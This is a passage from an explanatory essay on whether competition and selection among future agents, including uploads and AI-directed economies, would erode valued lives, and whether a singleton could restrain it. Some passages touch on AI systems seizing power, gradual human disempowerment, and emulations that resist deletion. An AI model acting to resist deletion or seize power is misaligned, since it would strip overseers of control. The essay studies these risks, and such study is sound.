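The example is strongest as an account of how farming spread. Assadi claims only that this is a plausible reading of the evidence, but ancient DNA gives it some support, at least in Europe. Geneticists have found that the early farmers in most of the continent descended mainly from people who had come from Anatolia, so farming did not spread there chiefly because local hunter-gatherers adopted it. The newcomers could have replaced the locals by having more surviving children as well as by fighting, and that would still be selection.

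However, competition with farmers cannot explain how farming began, because people in several parts of the world took it up independently, and the first farmers in each place had no farming neighbours. They may have planted a little more each year because it helped them at the time. Their choices could still have had a result that none of them wanted, if the extra food led to a population too large to live by hunting.

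It is harder to establish that almost no one would have chosen farming. Researchers can tell from a skeleton that someone was short of food, but not what that person would have given up for a food store or a permanent home. People might also have refused farming if they knew only about its first few thousand years, but accepted it if they knew about modern medicine too. Agriculture is therefore reasonable evidence that competition can override people's wishes on a very large scale. It is weaker evidence for Bostrom's fear, since farming societies kept consciousness, music and friendship, and some of their descendants now live much better than hunter-gatherers did.

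Modern societies seem to have more room for choice. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably make those countries more competitive. Some constitutions and religious practices have also lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

He gives two reasons why this freedom might be temporary. First, if people can extract only so much wealth from fixed resources, income per head must eventually stop rising, and population growth could push it back down to subsistence. Second, technology now changes so fast that selection has little time to favor the institutions best suited to any one level of it. If progress slowed or stopped, those institutions could spread.

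### Could play and art survive as displays?

Our ancestors enjoyed dancing and jokes long before contraception or modern wealth, so evolutionary disequilibrium cannot fully explain them. Biologists often explain them as costly signals. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry a large tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of health, and peahens have evolved to find it attractive. Wit and music may similarly show that a person has a good brain. Future agents would still need to convince one another of their qualities, so selection might preserve play, art and even consciousness.

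Bostrom cannot rule out that competition would preserve displays people value, but he gives three reasons not to rely on it. One is that many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and technologically advanced agents may well reproduce without sex, as uploads would.

Advanced agents might also have easier ways to prove what they are like. A bank already learns more about a customer's wealth from account statements than from an expensive watch. In future, an auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify that it has some ability. The certificate would be very hard to obtain falsely, and getting it could take much less effort than years of violin practice.

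Finally, a costly display can have no value in itself. Bostrom mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of north-western America, at which competing chiefs had large amounts of wealth publicly destroyed. Gang violence can also be a display of toughness. Even if costly signals survive, they may be more like what he calls a toad's "monosyllabic croak" than a nightingale's song.

His point about auditing assumes that the mind an agent shows an inspector is the one it will go on to run. If the agent could switch to another mind after the inspection, it would still have to prove itself in some other way, and a live performance might help. But this would preserve art only where art was the best test.

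### Can patient agents keep up?

In the growth calculation, eudaemonic agents fell behind because they spent part of their income each year on living well. If they saved it instead, they too could grow by 5 per cent a year and keep their 99 per cent share. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, has argued that agents with good values could compete in space in a similar way.

Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start settling an empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with happy lives and the other wants only to expand. The first can send out probes just as fast if it puts off its real aims until it has reached the most distant galaxies available. Its probes would have to carry extra instructions about what to do later, but since a probe needs a huge store of technical information anyway, Shulman suggests that these might add only a billionth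 to the data and slow the probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, or less than four days' travel at close to light speed. Random events such as collisions would matter far more.

The race can't go on for ever, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within some billions of light years can be reached. If it did, even a trillionth would be too much, since the faster probes would eventually enclose the slower ones. Shulman adds that error-correcting codes could make copying much more reliable than it is in living things, so the probes' goals need not mutate during the race. As free territory runs out, there is also less reason to burn resources for extra speed, and the patient civilisation can save the last places it reaches.

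In Hanson's model of the frontier, settlers give up nearly everything for speed, but he accepted much of this argument. He agreed that a group controlling a large part of the frontier could keep a large part of the unburned resources. To do so, it would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use an oasis for its own purposes only once that oasis had fallen too far behind to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

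Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues more generally that natural selection does not inherently favour selfishness. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive, gather resources and resist rivals as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself.

Christiano suggests that evolution does not seem to have worked this way so far because animals rarely plan far ahead. A rabbit does not eat in order to pursue distant goals, so selection had to shape its appetites directly. Humans plan further, but they cannot reliably pass on their values. Each generation brings its own, and a foundation that outlives its founder has to hire staff who slowly pull it back towards everyone else's. If people could build successors that reasoned about the far future and kept their makers' values, he thinks selection would no longer favour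 some of those values over others.

Competition would favour patience. Patient investors end up with more wealth because they spend less. People who care about politics a hundred years from now will use their influence to shape it, while others spend theirs on winning today. After a thousand years of this, Christiano expects the most influential people to be those who cared about what would happen in a thousand years. He thinks that people's long-term preferences are more altruistic than their short-term ones. He guesses that a mixture of everyone's long-term values would be perhaps ten times worse than his own by his own standards, but probably not a thousand times worse.

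A commenter pointed out that humans might not manage to build such value-preserving successors before much more evolution took place. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence and that he had not addressed this. He put the chance that people would handle it between 50 and 90 per cent. The commenter also worried that agents with stable values might be too inefficient to survive. Christiano thought that a rival unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won some irreversible victory first.

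Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, replies that patient agents may not be well-meaning, since religious and political fanatics also care strongly about the future. He tests the fanatics' effect with the replicator equation, *dx<sub>i</sub>*/*dt* = *x<sub>i</sub>*(*f<sub>i</sub>* − *f̄*), where *x<sub>i</sub>* is a group's share of the population, *f<sub>i</sub>* is the rate at which it spreads and *f̄* is the population's average rate. A group's share grows whenever the group spreads faster than average.

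In one of his runs, well-meaning people who care about the far future begin as 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics begin as 0.2 per cent and spread at 1.8, while everyone else spreads at 1. The well-meaning group rises to just over 20 per cent and then declines, because by then it is competing mostly with fanatics. At these rates, its share would fall back to about 1 per cent by the twentieth time step.

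Crawford does not claim that the rates are realistic. He thinks it implausible that any one fanatical group would always spread faster than the well-meaning, but equally implausible that the well-meaning would always outpace every such group. He also argues that people who care about the consequences of their actions will hesitate before doing anything drastic or irreversible, while someone who cares less may go ahead and change the future for everyone. If he is right, patience helps an agent save but may keep it from winning early.

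Neither side's growth rates include what agents lose by postponing the good life. Agents that give up leisure throughout a race would live much like the workers in Bostrom's second scenario. That may be worthwhile if nearly all the value lies in what they do afterwards, but if the race never ends, they will never get to live the good life they postponed.

### Values that make their holders lose

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith asks the same question about a world with AGI. He separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are meant to protect. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents care about. Carlsmith thinks human labour will become hopelessly uncompetitive with AI. Human values might still compete if AI systems worked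 to promote them.

This would require people to keep enough wealth and power to direct the AI. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that they might not. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, consumers and citizens. As AI takes over more of these roles, that dependence weakens and people gradually lose influence, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Carlsmith similarly argues in the ForeCast interview that markets respond to people who can pay, so a flourishing economy could ignore human needs if humans owned very little of it.

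Most of his talk concerns the possibility that some values give their holders a competitive advantage. This problem would remain even if every AI system faithfully followed its owner's values. He considers it harder than arms races and other contests that all the parties would prefer to avoid. He is fairly optimistic about those, because everyone has a reason to look for an agreement and better technology might make agreements easier to keep.

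Christiano calls the opposite view the "strategy-stealing assumption". This is roughly the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works best for their rivals, and so face no inherent disadvantage. For example, someone who wants happy people and someone who wants paperclips can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they use them at the end.

Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust-like" value system, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning a whole galaxy would get a settler to the next one 1 per cent faster. Agents that wanted to use the galaxy to support happy people or make paperclips would lose those resources by burning it, so they could agree not to. A locust-like agent would have no such reason to hold back, and a patient agent could copy its strategy only by destroying the resources it hoped to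 use later. Shulman's argument works if the extra speed is small or the race is short. Carlsmith says that the answer depends on the physics of space settlement, in which he is not an expert.

Good values might be a handicap in more ordinary ways too. An agent might refuse to lie or steal when its rivals do both, or it might spend resources protecting fragile human bodies. Agents that stop to reflect could lose to ones that do not. The most efficient political system might rely on exploiting its workers. Liberal societies have done well for a century or two, but Carlsmith thinks this is too short a trial to show that they would beat every possible alternative.

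He admits that his argument has a built-in advantage, because he can pick the most dangerous rival from the whole range of possible values. Real competition might never produce locusts. But he also sees a gradual pressure towards them, since an agent that comes to value power for its own sake may gain a small advantage over one that values it only as a means. He has also become uneasy about the word "locust", because it makes some agents sound like pests before anyone has asked what their lives are like.

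In the interview, Carlsmith says that even if there are moral truths, superintelligent agents might not discover them and act on them. He compares morality to a branch of mathematics in which wrong answers made an agent more powerful. General intelligence would tend to produce the right answers, but strong enough selection could still favour minds with a blind spot for that one subject. Agents might also know what is good but care less and less about doing it.

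Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require constraining competition a good deal, at least from agents with locust-like values. He finds this frightening, because the power to prevent some kinds of agent from arising could easily produce tyranny or a world where no one learns anything new.

### Hanson's case for competition

Hanson expects much of what Bostrom fears but is much less alarmed by it. On The Not Unreasonable Podcast, he predicted that competition would mostly remain strong and called this one of the most robust things we can use to predict strange future worlds. His *On Evolved Values* (2021) predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. When conditions vary, a simple abstract goal should work better than a collection of separate appetites. For example, contraception lets people satisfy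 a desire for sex without having children, but people who wanted children for their own sake would still try to have them. Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows, though he says he has long been used to the idea that our distant descendants will be weird.

He has since changed his mind somewhat. In *More On Evolved Values*, he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression on others. Some part of an agent may know that it wants only long-term evolutionary success, but the agent may do better if its conscious mind professes other values. Our descendants might therefore sound more like us than he first predicted, though this would matter little if the values they professed didn't affect what they did.

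Hanson views competition more favourably, partly because he thinks it should eventually cure short-sightedness. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, he says people neglect the distant future partly because of collective action problems. Each child carries only half of a parent's genes, so it gets only half as much of the parent's attention. He expects our descendants to take much longer views and think more carefully about what they can do under competition. He complains that people who claim to take a long view today mostly debate what they want and pay little attention to such constraints.

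In more recent writing, Hanson has also argued that too little competition is dangerous. Cultures that face weak selection can drift into habits that make them shrink or fail, and he thinks capitalist competition might keep them adaptive. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of uploads who work most of the time for wages near subsistence. He thinks their lives could still be worth living. If so, a return to Malthusian conditions would be much less of a disaster than Bostrom's scenarios suggest, provided the workers remained conscious and could find some satisfaction in their work.

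Hanson and Christiano both think selection will favour agents who plan far ahead, but they disagree about what such agents will want. Christiano thinks agents with almost any long-term goal would behave the same way while competing, so selection would not favour one goal over another. Hanson expects the goal of having descendants to win because it is simple and directly useful. Given enough time, even a small advantage could make that goal dominant.

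### What the answer depends on

If rivals' yearly growth rate is higher by *s*, the eudaemonic share falls from 99 per cent to half in about 4.6/*s* years. That is 460 years for an advantage of one percentage point and 4.6 million years for one part in a million. Bostrom's fears are therefore most serious if valued activities use a lot of resources, or if competition continues for a very long time at a stable level of technology. If those activities use very few resources and competition ends when the reachable territory runs out, most of the original values could survive.

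Nobody knows how many resources consciousness requires. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether any agent that can model itself and examine its own thoughts would be conscious. If so, selection for intelligence would preserve consciousness without anyone having to protect it, and Bostrom's outsourcers would lose it only if they could divide a mind into parts that lacked these abilities. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure. Cooperation may survive because it is useful, but kindness to the weak might bring no advantage. He also doubts that efficient things are always beautiful, since missiles are not especially beautiful and factories are only "okay".

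A world of constant competition might be more varied than one filled with paperclips, because there may be no single best type of agent. Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If each type can beat some others but loses to the rest, many could survive together. This would make the future more interesting, but people might not value any of the surviving types.

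It is also uncertain whether territory is easier to defend than to take. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage in space, and estimated that ignoring locusts would therefore lose about a fifth of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. If defence is easier, a civilisation could secure its territory and spend the rest of its resources on living well. But if attack is easier, it would have to keep building weapons for as long as it had an ambitious neighbour, and the neighbour might enjoy the arms race.

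## How could a singleton hold evolutionary pressure in check?

If competition favours agents that lack what people value, Bostrom sees only two ways to protect eudaemonic agents. A society can stop their rivals from arising, or it can change the fitness function so that eudaemonic agents spread at least as fast. He denies that the fitter type deserves to win. If a plague killed every mammal, the pathogens would have proved fitter, but the outcome would not be good.

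### Preventing unwanted types

Copying errors are the easiest source of new types to control. An upload could compare each copy of itself with the original several times before running it. Engineers could encrypt the instructions of self-copying machines so that almost any random change would destroy the machine instead of altering it. Even biological parents could screen embryos for unwanted mutations.

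But new types also arise when the copying is perfect. Uploads that share mental modules may combine them in new ways, with unforeseen effects. An enhanced mind may acquire new desires as well as new abilities. Someone who starts out eudaemonic can also come to care only about expansion as they grow up, learn or encounter a persuasive idea. To prevent all this, a society might have to ban personal experiments, enhancement and social change. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

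Prevention would also come too late, because people already differ. Bostrom assumes that at least some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could, and would happily give up leisure to do so. If one upload in a million is like this, and these uploads double in number every week while the others double every two weeks, the faster group would make up half the population after about 40 weeks. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people, so he gives prevention only a supporting role. It makes sense where the harm is clear and a ban would sacrifice little, as with a law against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

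### Changing the fitness function

Laws and attitudes already affect which types spread, so Bostrom thinks it is misleading to describe supporting eudaemonic agents as helping the weak and unfit. The crudest way for a singleton to support them would be to ban minds from outsourcing their abilities to separate modules, but it would then lose everything that outsourcing produces. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues where it brings the greatest returns. A singleton could also restrict what non-eudaemonic agents may own, limit how often uploads copy themselves, or outlaw only the most dangerous types.

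Suppose eudaemonic agents and their rivals start with equal wealth, but the rivals' wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and the eudaemonic agents' by 4 per cent. If the singleton takes half a percentage point from the rivals' growth and gives it to the eudaemonic agents, both grow by 4.5 per cent and their shares stay equal for as long as the policy lasts.

The same method works for other starting shares. If the rivals hold a fraction *x* of all wealth, a tax of 1 − *x* percentage points on their growth pays for a subsidy of *x* points, and both types grow by 4 + *x* per cent. With *x* = 0.9, the tax is 0.1 points, the subsidy is 0.9 points and both types grow by 4.9 per cent. Protecting a small eudaemonic minority therefore lowers the rivals' growth only slightly, while protecting a large majority lowers it by nearly a full point. The calculation assumes that the tax doesn't change how hard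 anyone works and that the authority can tell the two types apart.

Bostrom is concerned only with non-eudaemonic agents that would shrink the total room available to eudaemonic ones. Many others might be harmless or useful, as other species are to humans. He therefore does not want to make every way of life favourable to eudaemonic agents, which would amount to eliminating all non-eudaemonic agents.

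### Why a free market might not be enough

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would protect eudaemonic agents. The case for relying on the market is that people who value eudaemonic life could pay for it themselves. Governments do not usually tax investment to get people to enjoy their money now, and it is not obvious why they should start.

The market would protect eudaemonic agents only if property rights held. Powerful rivals might rob them in a coup or a series of small raids, or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain because they are less productive. Even if existing rights were perfectly enforced, the cosmic commons would still be open to whoever arrived first.

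Bostrom does not think an open war over resources would necessarily wipe out the eudaemonic agents. Alliances might include agents of both types, and advanced agents might be able to bind themselves to an alliance permanently by altering their own motives. Some eudaemonic agents could then bargain for a safe place in the winning coalition. But a coalition that kept the peace for ever would itself be a kind of singleton, and he would rather create one without a war.

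Preferences may also change. Suppose 1 per cent of each generation of eudaemonic agents takes up other values and nobody moves the other way. The eudaemonic share of the population then halves in 69 generations, even if both types have equally many children. Bostrom suggests that agents might make "safety pacts", in which they empower someone they trust to undo changes to their minds that their earlier selves would have rejected.

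His remaining reason is free riding. A million people might all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future. Suppose each dollar given to a conservation fund is worth a thousandth of a cent to each of them, or ten dollars to the whole group. If everyone gave $100, each would get $1,000 worth of benefit. But someone who gives $100 alone gets back only a tenth of a cent, so each person spends the money on something else and the fund stays empty.

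A national government could overcome this by taxing its citizens, and it could also enforce their property rights. These reasons support some public authority, but they do not yet show that it must cover the whole world.

### Selection among countries

Bostrom argues for a world-wide authority because selection would otherwise resume between countries. Suppose one country adopts the tax and grows by 4.5 per cent a year, while a rival country contains only the faster type and grows by 5 per cent. With continuous growth, the ratio of the first country's wealth to the second's is multiplied by *e*<sup>−0.005*t*</sup> over *t* years, so after 200 years it is about 37 per cent of its starting value.

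The tax would be costly even if both countries began with the same mix of people. At first both would grow by an average of 4.5 per cent a year, because the tax only redistributes wealth. But in the untaxed country the faster type would make up an increasing share of the economy, and growth would rise towards 5 per cent. The taxed country would be about 65 per cent as wealthy as the untaxed one after 200 years, and about 16 per cent as wealthy after 500.

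The protected types would thrive at home while their country became marginal. Eventually a stronger neighbour might conquer it, or its government might abandon the policy to keep up with its rivals. Bostrom adds that a government that foresaw this might cut back its support well before any rival overtook it. The process could be very fast among uploads. If the growth rates in the example were weekly instead of yearly, the country would fall equally far behind in under four years.

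A singleton has no external competitors, so it can accept slower growth without falling behind anyone. In Lewontin's terms, selection needs a population whose members differ, so it cannot act among world orders when there is only one.

How urgent this is depends on the size of the disadvantage. In the first example, a country that started ten times as wealthy as its rival would keep its lead for about 460 years. Bostrom also assumes that protecting eudaemonic agents brings a country no offsetting advantage. If protecting them attracted talented migrants or made citizens more loyal, for instance, the country might not fall behind.

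### Organisms and insect colonies

Genes in a genome, cells in a body and insects in a colony can also multiply at the expense of the whole. These larger individuals formed when independent ones joined together, in events biologists call "major transitions". Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that the larger individuals could become stable only where something held conflict among their parts in check.

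The making of eggs and sperm is an example. Human chromosomes come in pairs, and each egg or sperm normally receives one from each pair, with an even chance for either. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) attributes much of the unity of the genome to this fairness. A chromosome that can't beat its partner can leave more copies only if the whole organism has more offspring. The equal odds remove the difference in growth between the chromosomes, much as the tax did between the two types.

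Frank also models groups whose members police one another. Let *z* be how hard an individual competes with its neighbours and *a* how much it invests in stopping them from competing, with *z̄* and *ā* as the group averages. Policing has a cost *c*. If competing has no direct cost, the individual's fitness is

*w* = (1 − *ca*) × [*ā* + (1 − *ā*)*z*/*z̄*] × [1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*]

The first factor is the strength an individual has left after contributing to policing. The second is its share of the group's resources. Policing divides a fraction *ā* of these resources equally, and the rest goes to members in proportion to how hard they compete. The third factor is the group's success, which unpoliced competition reduces. When policing is complete, *ā* equals 1, and an individual gains nothing by competing harder.

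Without policing, group members restrain themselves only to the extent that they are related. If their relatedness is *r*, competition settles at *z* = 1 − *r* and everyone's fitness is *r*. With complete policing, everyone's fitness is 1 − *c*, where *c* is the fitness lost to policing. Frank finds that policing begins to spread when *r* < 1 − *c*. For example, if *r* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.3, complete policing would raise fitness from 0.25 to 0.7, but close relatives with *r* = 0.9 would do better without it. Policing is therefore most useful when members are least related, and *The evolution of competition and policing* reports that data from wasps fit this pattern.

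Honeybees are a good example of enforcement. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) explain in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* that a honeybee queen mates tens of times, so many of her daughters are only half-sisters. These workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, but other workers eat the eggs. In Frank's calculation, a worker's relatedness is 1/2 to the queen's sons and 1/4 + 1/(2*n*) to another worker's sons, where *n* is the effective number of males the queen mated with. Workers gain by replacing each other's eggs with the queen's when *n* is greater than 2. When *n* is 10, for example, a worker's relatedness is 0.5 to the queen's sons and 0.3 to another worker's sons.

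A body starts with much less conflict, because its cells all descend from one cell and are nearly identical genetically. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma has argued that conflict played very little part in the origin of either bodies or insect colonies with permanent worker castes. Bourke agrees about bodies but thinks early insect colonies were different, because a worker could gain by replacing the queen, while her sisters would prefer her not to. As colonies grew, each worker had less chance of replacing the queen, which made this conflict easier to resolve. Growth made conflict within bodies harder to resolve, because more cell divisions produced more mutations.

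Cancer can develop when mutations make some cells divide faster than their neighbours, and this can happen in any of the roughly 100 trillion cells in a human body. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as a breakdown of five kinds of cooperation. Cancer cells multiply when they should not, fail to die, stop doing their specialised work, take too many resources and damage their surroundings. The researchers call this cheating, though they do not mean that the cells follow a plan.

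Bodies have many defences against cancer. Damaged cells often kill themselves, and the immune system destroys others. Elephants have far more cells than humans but die of cancer less often, which Ågren and colleagues suggest may be because they carry extra copies of a gene that makes damaged cells die. These defences have made large, long-lived animals possible, but Aktipis and colleagues still found disorganised growths in every form of multicellular life.

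Enforcement can also remain incomplete for a very long time. About half of the human genome consists of transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new places and often harm their hosts. When one of these elements spread through fruit flies, American populations took less than 40 years to evolve a way to silence it. Ågren and colleagues describe the result as a continuing arms race. A singleton might similarly have to keep revising its rules as agents found ways around them.

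Organisms also allow some competition among their parts. In fruit flies and mammals, healthy cells can recognise and eliminate weaker neighbours. According to *Cancer as a disease of old age*, disrupting this process makes flies age early, while strengthening it extends their lives. Healthy cells can also remove cells that have begun to turn cancerous. This is a reason for a singleton to change the fitness function rather than freeze society in place, since competition under the right rules can remove faults that no designer foresaw.

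### A population of one

Bodies and hives evolved their controls because they competed with other bodies and hives. Bodies that suppressed cancer left more offspring, so the better defences spread over many generations. *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution* states that multicellular organisms could not emerge until selection among organisms had produced ways to suppress selection among cells.

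John Stewart, who studies large-scale trends in evolution, sees the same pattern in human institutions. *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity* (Stewart, 2019) uses "management" to mean any process with the power to reward cooperators and suppress free riders. For example, a company dismisses employees who do no work, and a state punishes thieves. Stewart expects management to spread to ever larger groups. But he points out that Earth can have only one global organisation at a time, so competition among such organisations cannot build good controls or weed out bad ones. He concludes that people would have to create good controls deliberately.

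A singleton's lack of rivals seriously weakens the comparison with biology. It lets the singleton sustain the tax, but it also means that no rival will punish the singleton for running the tax badly. A country with a corrupt police force may lose a war or its best workers, while a singleton with the same fault could carry on for centuries. We also can't tell from surviving organisms how often such controls fail, because, as Bourke notes, lineages in which internal conflict became overwhelming may have died out.

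People may also cooperate less when they have no outside competitor. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* describes an experiment with a public goods game, in which each player can contribute to a shared pot or keep the money and still benefit from others' contributions. In the experiment, competition between groups sharply increased contributions within them and raised average earnings. A singleton would lack this support for cooperation. However, the result comes from a short game, and a lasting government has courts and habits of obedience that the players lacked.

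### Shulman's superorganisms

Cells cooperate easily because they are copies of one another. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers what would happen if minds were copies too. Uploads, which he calls emulations, could form a "superorganism", a group of related emulations that are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Such a group could be very productive. People work much better when they are fresh than when they are tired or bored. A superorganism could save an emulation at its most productive moment, make a new copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for jobs that take less than an hour. The group could also try out different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best ones and delete the others. Emulations that cared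 about their own survival would resist being deleted.

Some people might accept deletion. On some philosophical views, psychological continuity is what matters in survival, so losing one copy while another lives on would be no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other people might see each copy's death as a sacrifice for a cause, like a soldier's.

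Shulman argues that competition would favour these people. With wages near subsistence, as in Bostrom's upload economy, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid other emulations for the hardware that all of them need to exist. One country could outlaw the practice, but if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed it might soon dominate the rest. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. If a first strike would destroy an enemy but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers, ordinary individuals would see this as a disaster, while a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies.

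This argument repeats Bostrom's worry about selection among countries, but Shulman adds that the same abilities could help to stop that selection. A government could staff its police, army and civil service with copies of a few thoroughly tested emulations. It would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, so that no official had time to develop new loyalties. There could be one such copy for every resident. These copies could enforce limits on reproduction or a liberal constitution, but also permanent totalitarian rule.

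Two governments that distrusted each other could use similar methods to enforce a treaty. They would form inspection teams with members from both sides and run them inside a program whose code anyone could examine. The inspectors could go anywhere and report violations, but only in short, public messages, so that they couldn't pass on secrets. Afterwards the teams would return to their saved states and forget what they had seen. Shulman suggests that this arrangement could grow into a singleton as more governments joined.

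Competition might have changed the emulations a great deal by then. Risky changes to their minds would spread if they raised productivity, so the singleton might protect values that humans today would find worthless. Shulman therefore recommends choosing and testing the first emulations very carefully.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson criticises the argument. He observes that values are more unified within one brain than within a family, and within a firm than within a nation. As groups grow, their parts adapt to different conditions, and finding and removing differences in their values could come to require a lot of resources. A group that keeps resetting its copies to one saved mind would also lose much of what they learn. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

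Hanson also thinks property rights and contracts could provide most of the same benefits. Before making a copy, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware. He argues that Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than today's, not that one would cover the world.

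His objections are strongest against the claim that competition would produce a world-wide superorganism. They are weaker against the idea of reset police, because only the officials would need shared values and everyone else could go on specialising. But officials who forget everything they learn would face opponents who remember, so the government would have to keep updating the saved minds and test each new version for loyalty.

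### Factions and ideas inside the singleton

A singleton with no rivals would still contain a population of parties, firms, officials and beliefs. Bostrom accepts that it would have to regulate this population so that no internal challenge could overthrow its constitution. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, points out that internal competition makes states different from organisms. Markets, elections and the pursuit of status all involve competition within a state, and the results shape what the state does.

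A faction could use this competition to capture the tax. In the earlier example, the authority sets a half-point tax and a half-point subsidy. A group that grows by 5 per cent but passes for eudaemonic would pay no tax and collect the subsidy, so it would grow by 5.5 per cent while everyone else grew by 4.5 per cent. If it started with 1 per cent of all wealth, it would have half after about 460 years, if the subsidy could last that long. The tax would then favour whatever satisfied the inspectors. If they looked for music and friendship, agents might learn to display these without enjoying them.

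Better inspection might solve this, but factions that got their own people chosen as inspectors would gain more from the system than factions that obeyed it. A tax on growth wouldn't prevent this, so the singleton would also need limits on what officials can gain, such as fixed terms or random selection. Drawing inspectors by lot would be somewhat like the fair lottery among chromosomes, because no faction could increase its share of the posts by competing for them.

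Ideas are harder to control because they can spread without anyone having more children or more money. Tomasik describes ideas as competing for human attention and adapting to people's tastes. A belief that eudaemonic life is wasteful could win over the whole population in one generation, including the officials who set the subsidy. Tomasik adds that values drift when there is little selection on them.

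Banning dangerous ideas would lead back to the fossilised world that Bostrom wants to avoid. He argues that a singleton can allow novelty and experiment because it keeps the power to intervene later if something goes badly wrong. This works against a movement that the authorities recognise as a threat, but not if the movement has already persuaded them.

### Distant colonies

Settlers could escape all these controls if they left before the singleton was sure of their loyalty, because a police craft might take a century to catch them. Shulman likewise assumes that emulations would have to form a singleton before dispersing in space.

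Bostrom regards this as a technical problem. The singleton could give every colonist a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One law would require colonists to make sure any descendants shared this desire. Another would require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero. The singleton could also postpone settling space widely until it had the technology to do this.

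Even if the probability that a new colony breaks the laws approaches zero, a defection can still be certain in the end, because the number of launches keeps rising. Suppose the *n*th launch has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of producing a colony that breaks the laws, independently of the others. The chance that none of the first *n* colonies does so is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × *n*/(*n* + 1), which equals 1/(*n* + 1). This shrinks towards zero as launches continue, so some colony will eventually break the laws.

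If the risk is 1/(*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> instead, the chance that no colony ever defects is one half. The singleton could raise that chance to 99.9 per cent by launching nothing until the risk had fallen to one in a million, provided the risk then continued to fall by the same formula. Bostrom's proposal could therefore work, but only if checks improve quickly compared with the number of launches.

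It would be difficult to keep improving the tests everywhere. A colony 10,000 light years away could not learn of a new test for at least 10,000 years, so it would have to develop its own or rely on an old one. The calculation also assumes that defections are independent. But if all colonists shared the same design, one hidden flaw could make many of them defect.

A single defector would not necessarily end the singleton's control, because loyal colonies nearby would want to stop it. If attack is easier than defence, they could combine against it. If defence is easier, the loyal colonies would be safe from conquest, but so would the defector, and a defector at the frontier could keep expanding into empty space.

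## Could anything short of a singleton do the same?

A singleton could protect eudaemonic agents because it would have no outside rival to overtake it. Assadi sets out a three-stage model in which two other conditions might stop competition from deciding the future. The first stage is a world government, which could ban a practice that gives its users an advantage. Without one, independent powers might agree to give up the practice and enforce the agreement among themselves. If that fails too, each power could still live as it liked, provided defence were so much easier than attack that it could ignore its neighbours.

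None of these conditions guarantees that humanity will choose its future, since a world government could have the power to restrain competition and never use it. But Assadi finds it difficult to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future if all three were missing. If they could not, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who gives each condition an even chance gets a lower bound of 12.5 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, they would have to be about 78 per cent confident in each condition, or 99 per cent confident in one of them. The calculation leaves aside futures in which humanity dies out or AI systems seize power. Assadi gives no estimate of his own, but thinks it would be a serious mistake to rule out an evolutionary future.

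He is undecided about the prospects of world government. Human societies have grown from small bands into a global economy, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. He also fears that a world government could become a global tyranny and suggests that coordination may be the more promising aim.

### Agreement among independent powers

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that only a state could stop people from overusing a shared resource, either by managing it or by enforcing property rights. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later found many communities that had prevented overuse without either. Assadi uses her example of the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered places, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with one another. Each fisher drew a starting place by lot and moved one place along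 every day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, which was easy because anyone who found another boat in his place could see who was cheating and had an immediate reason to object.

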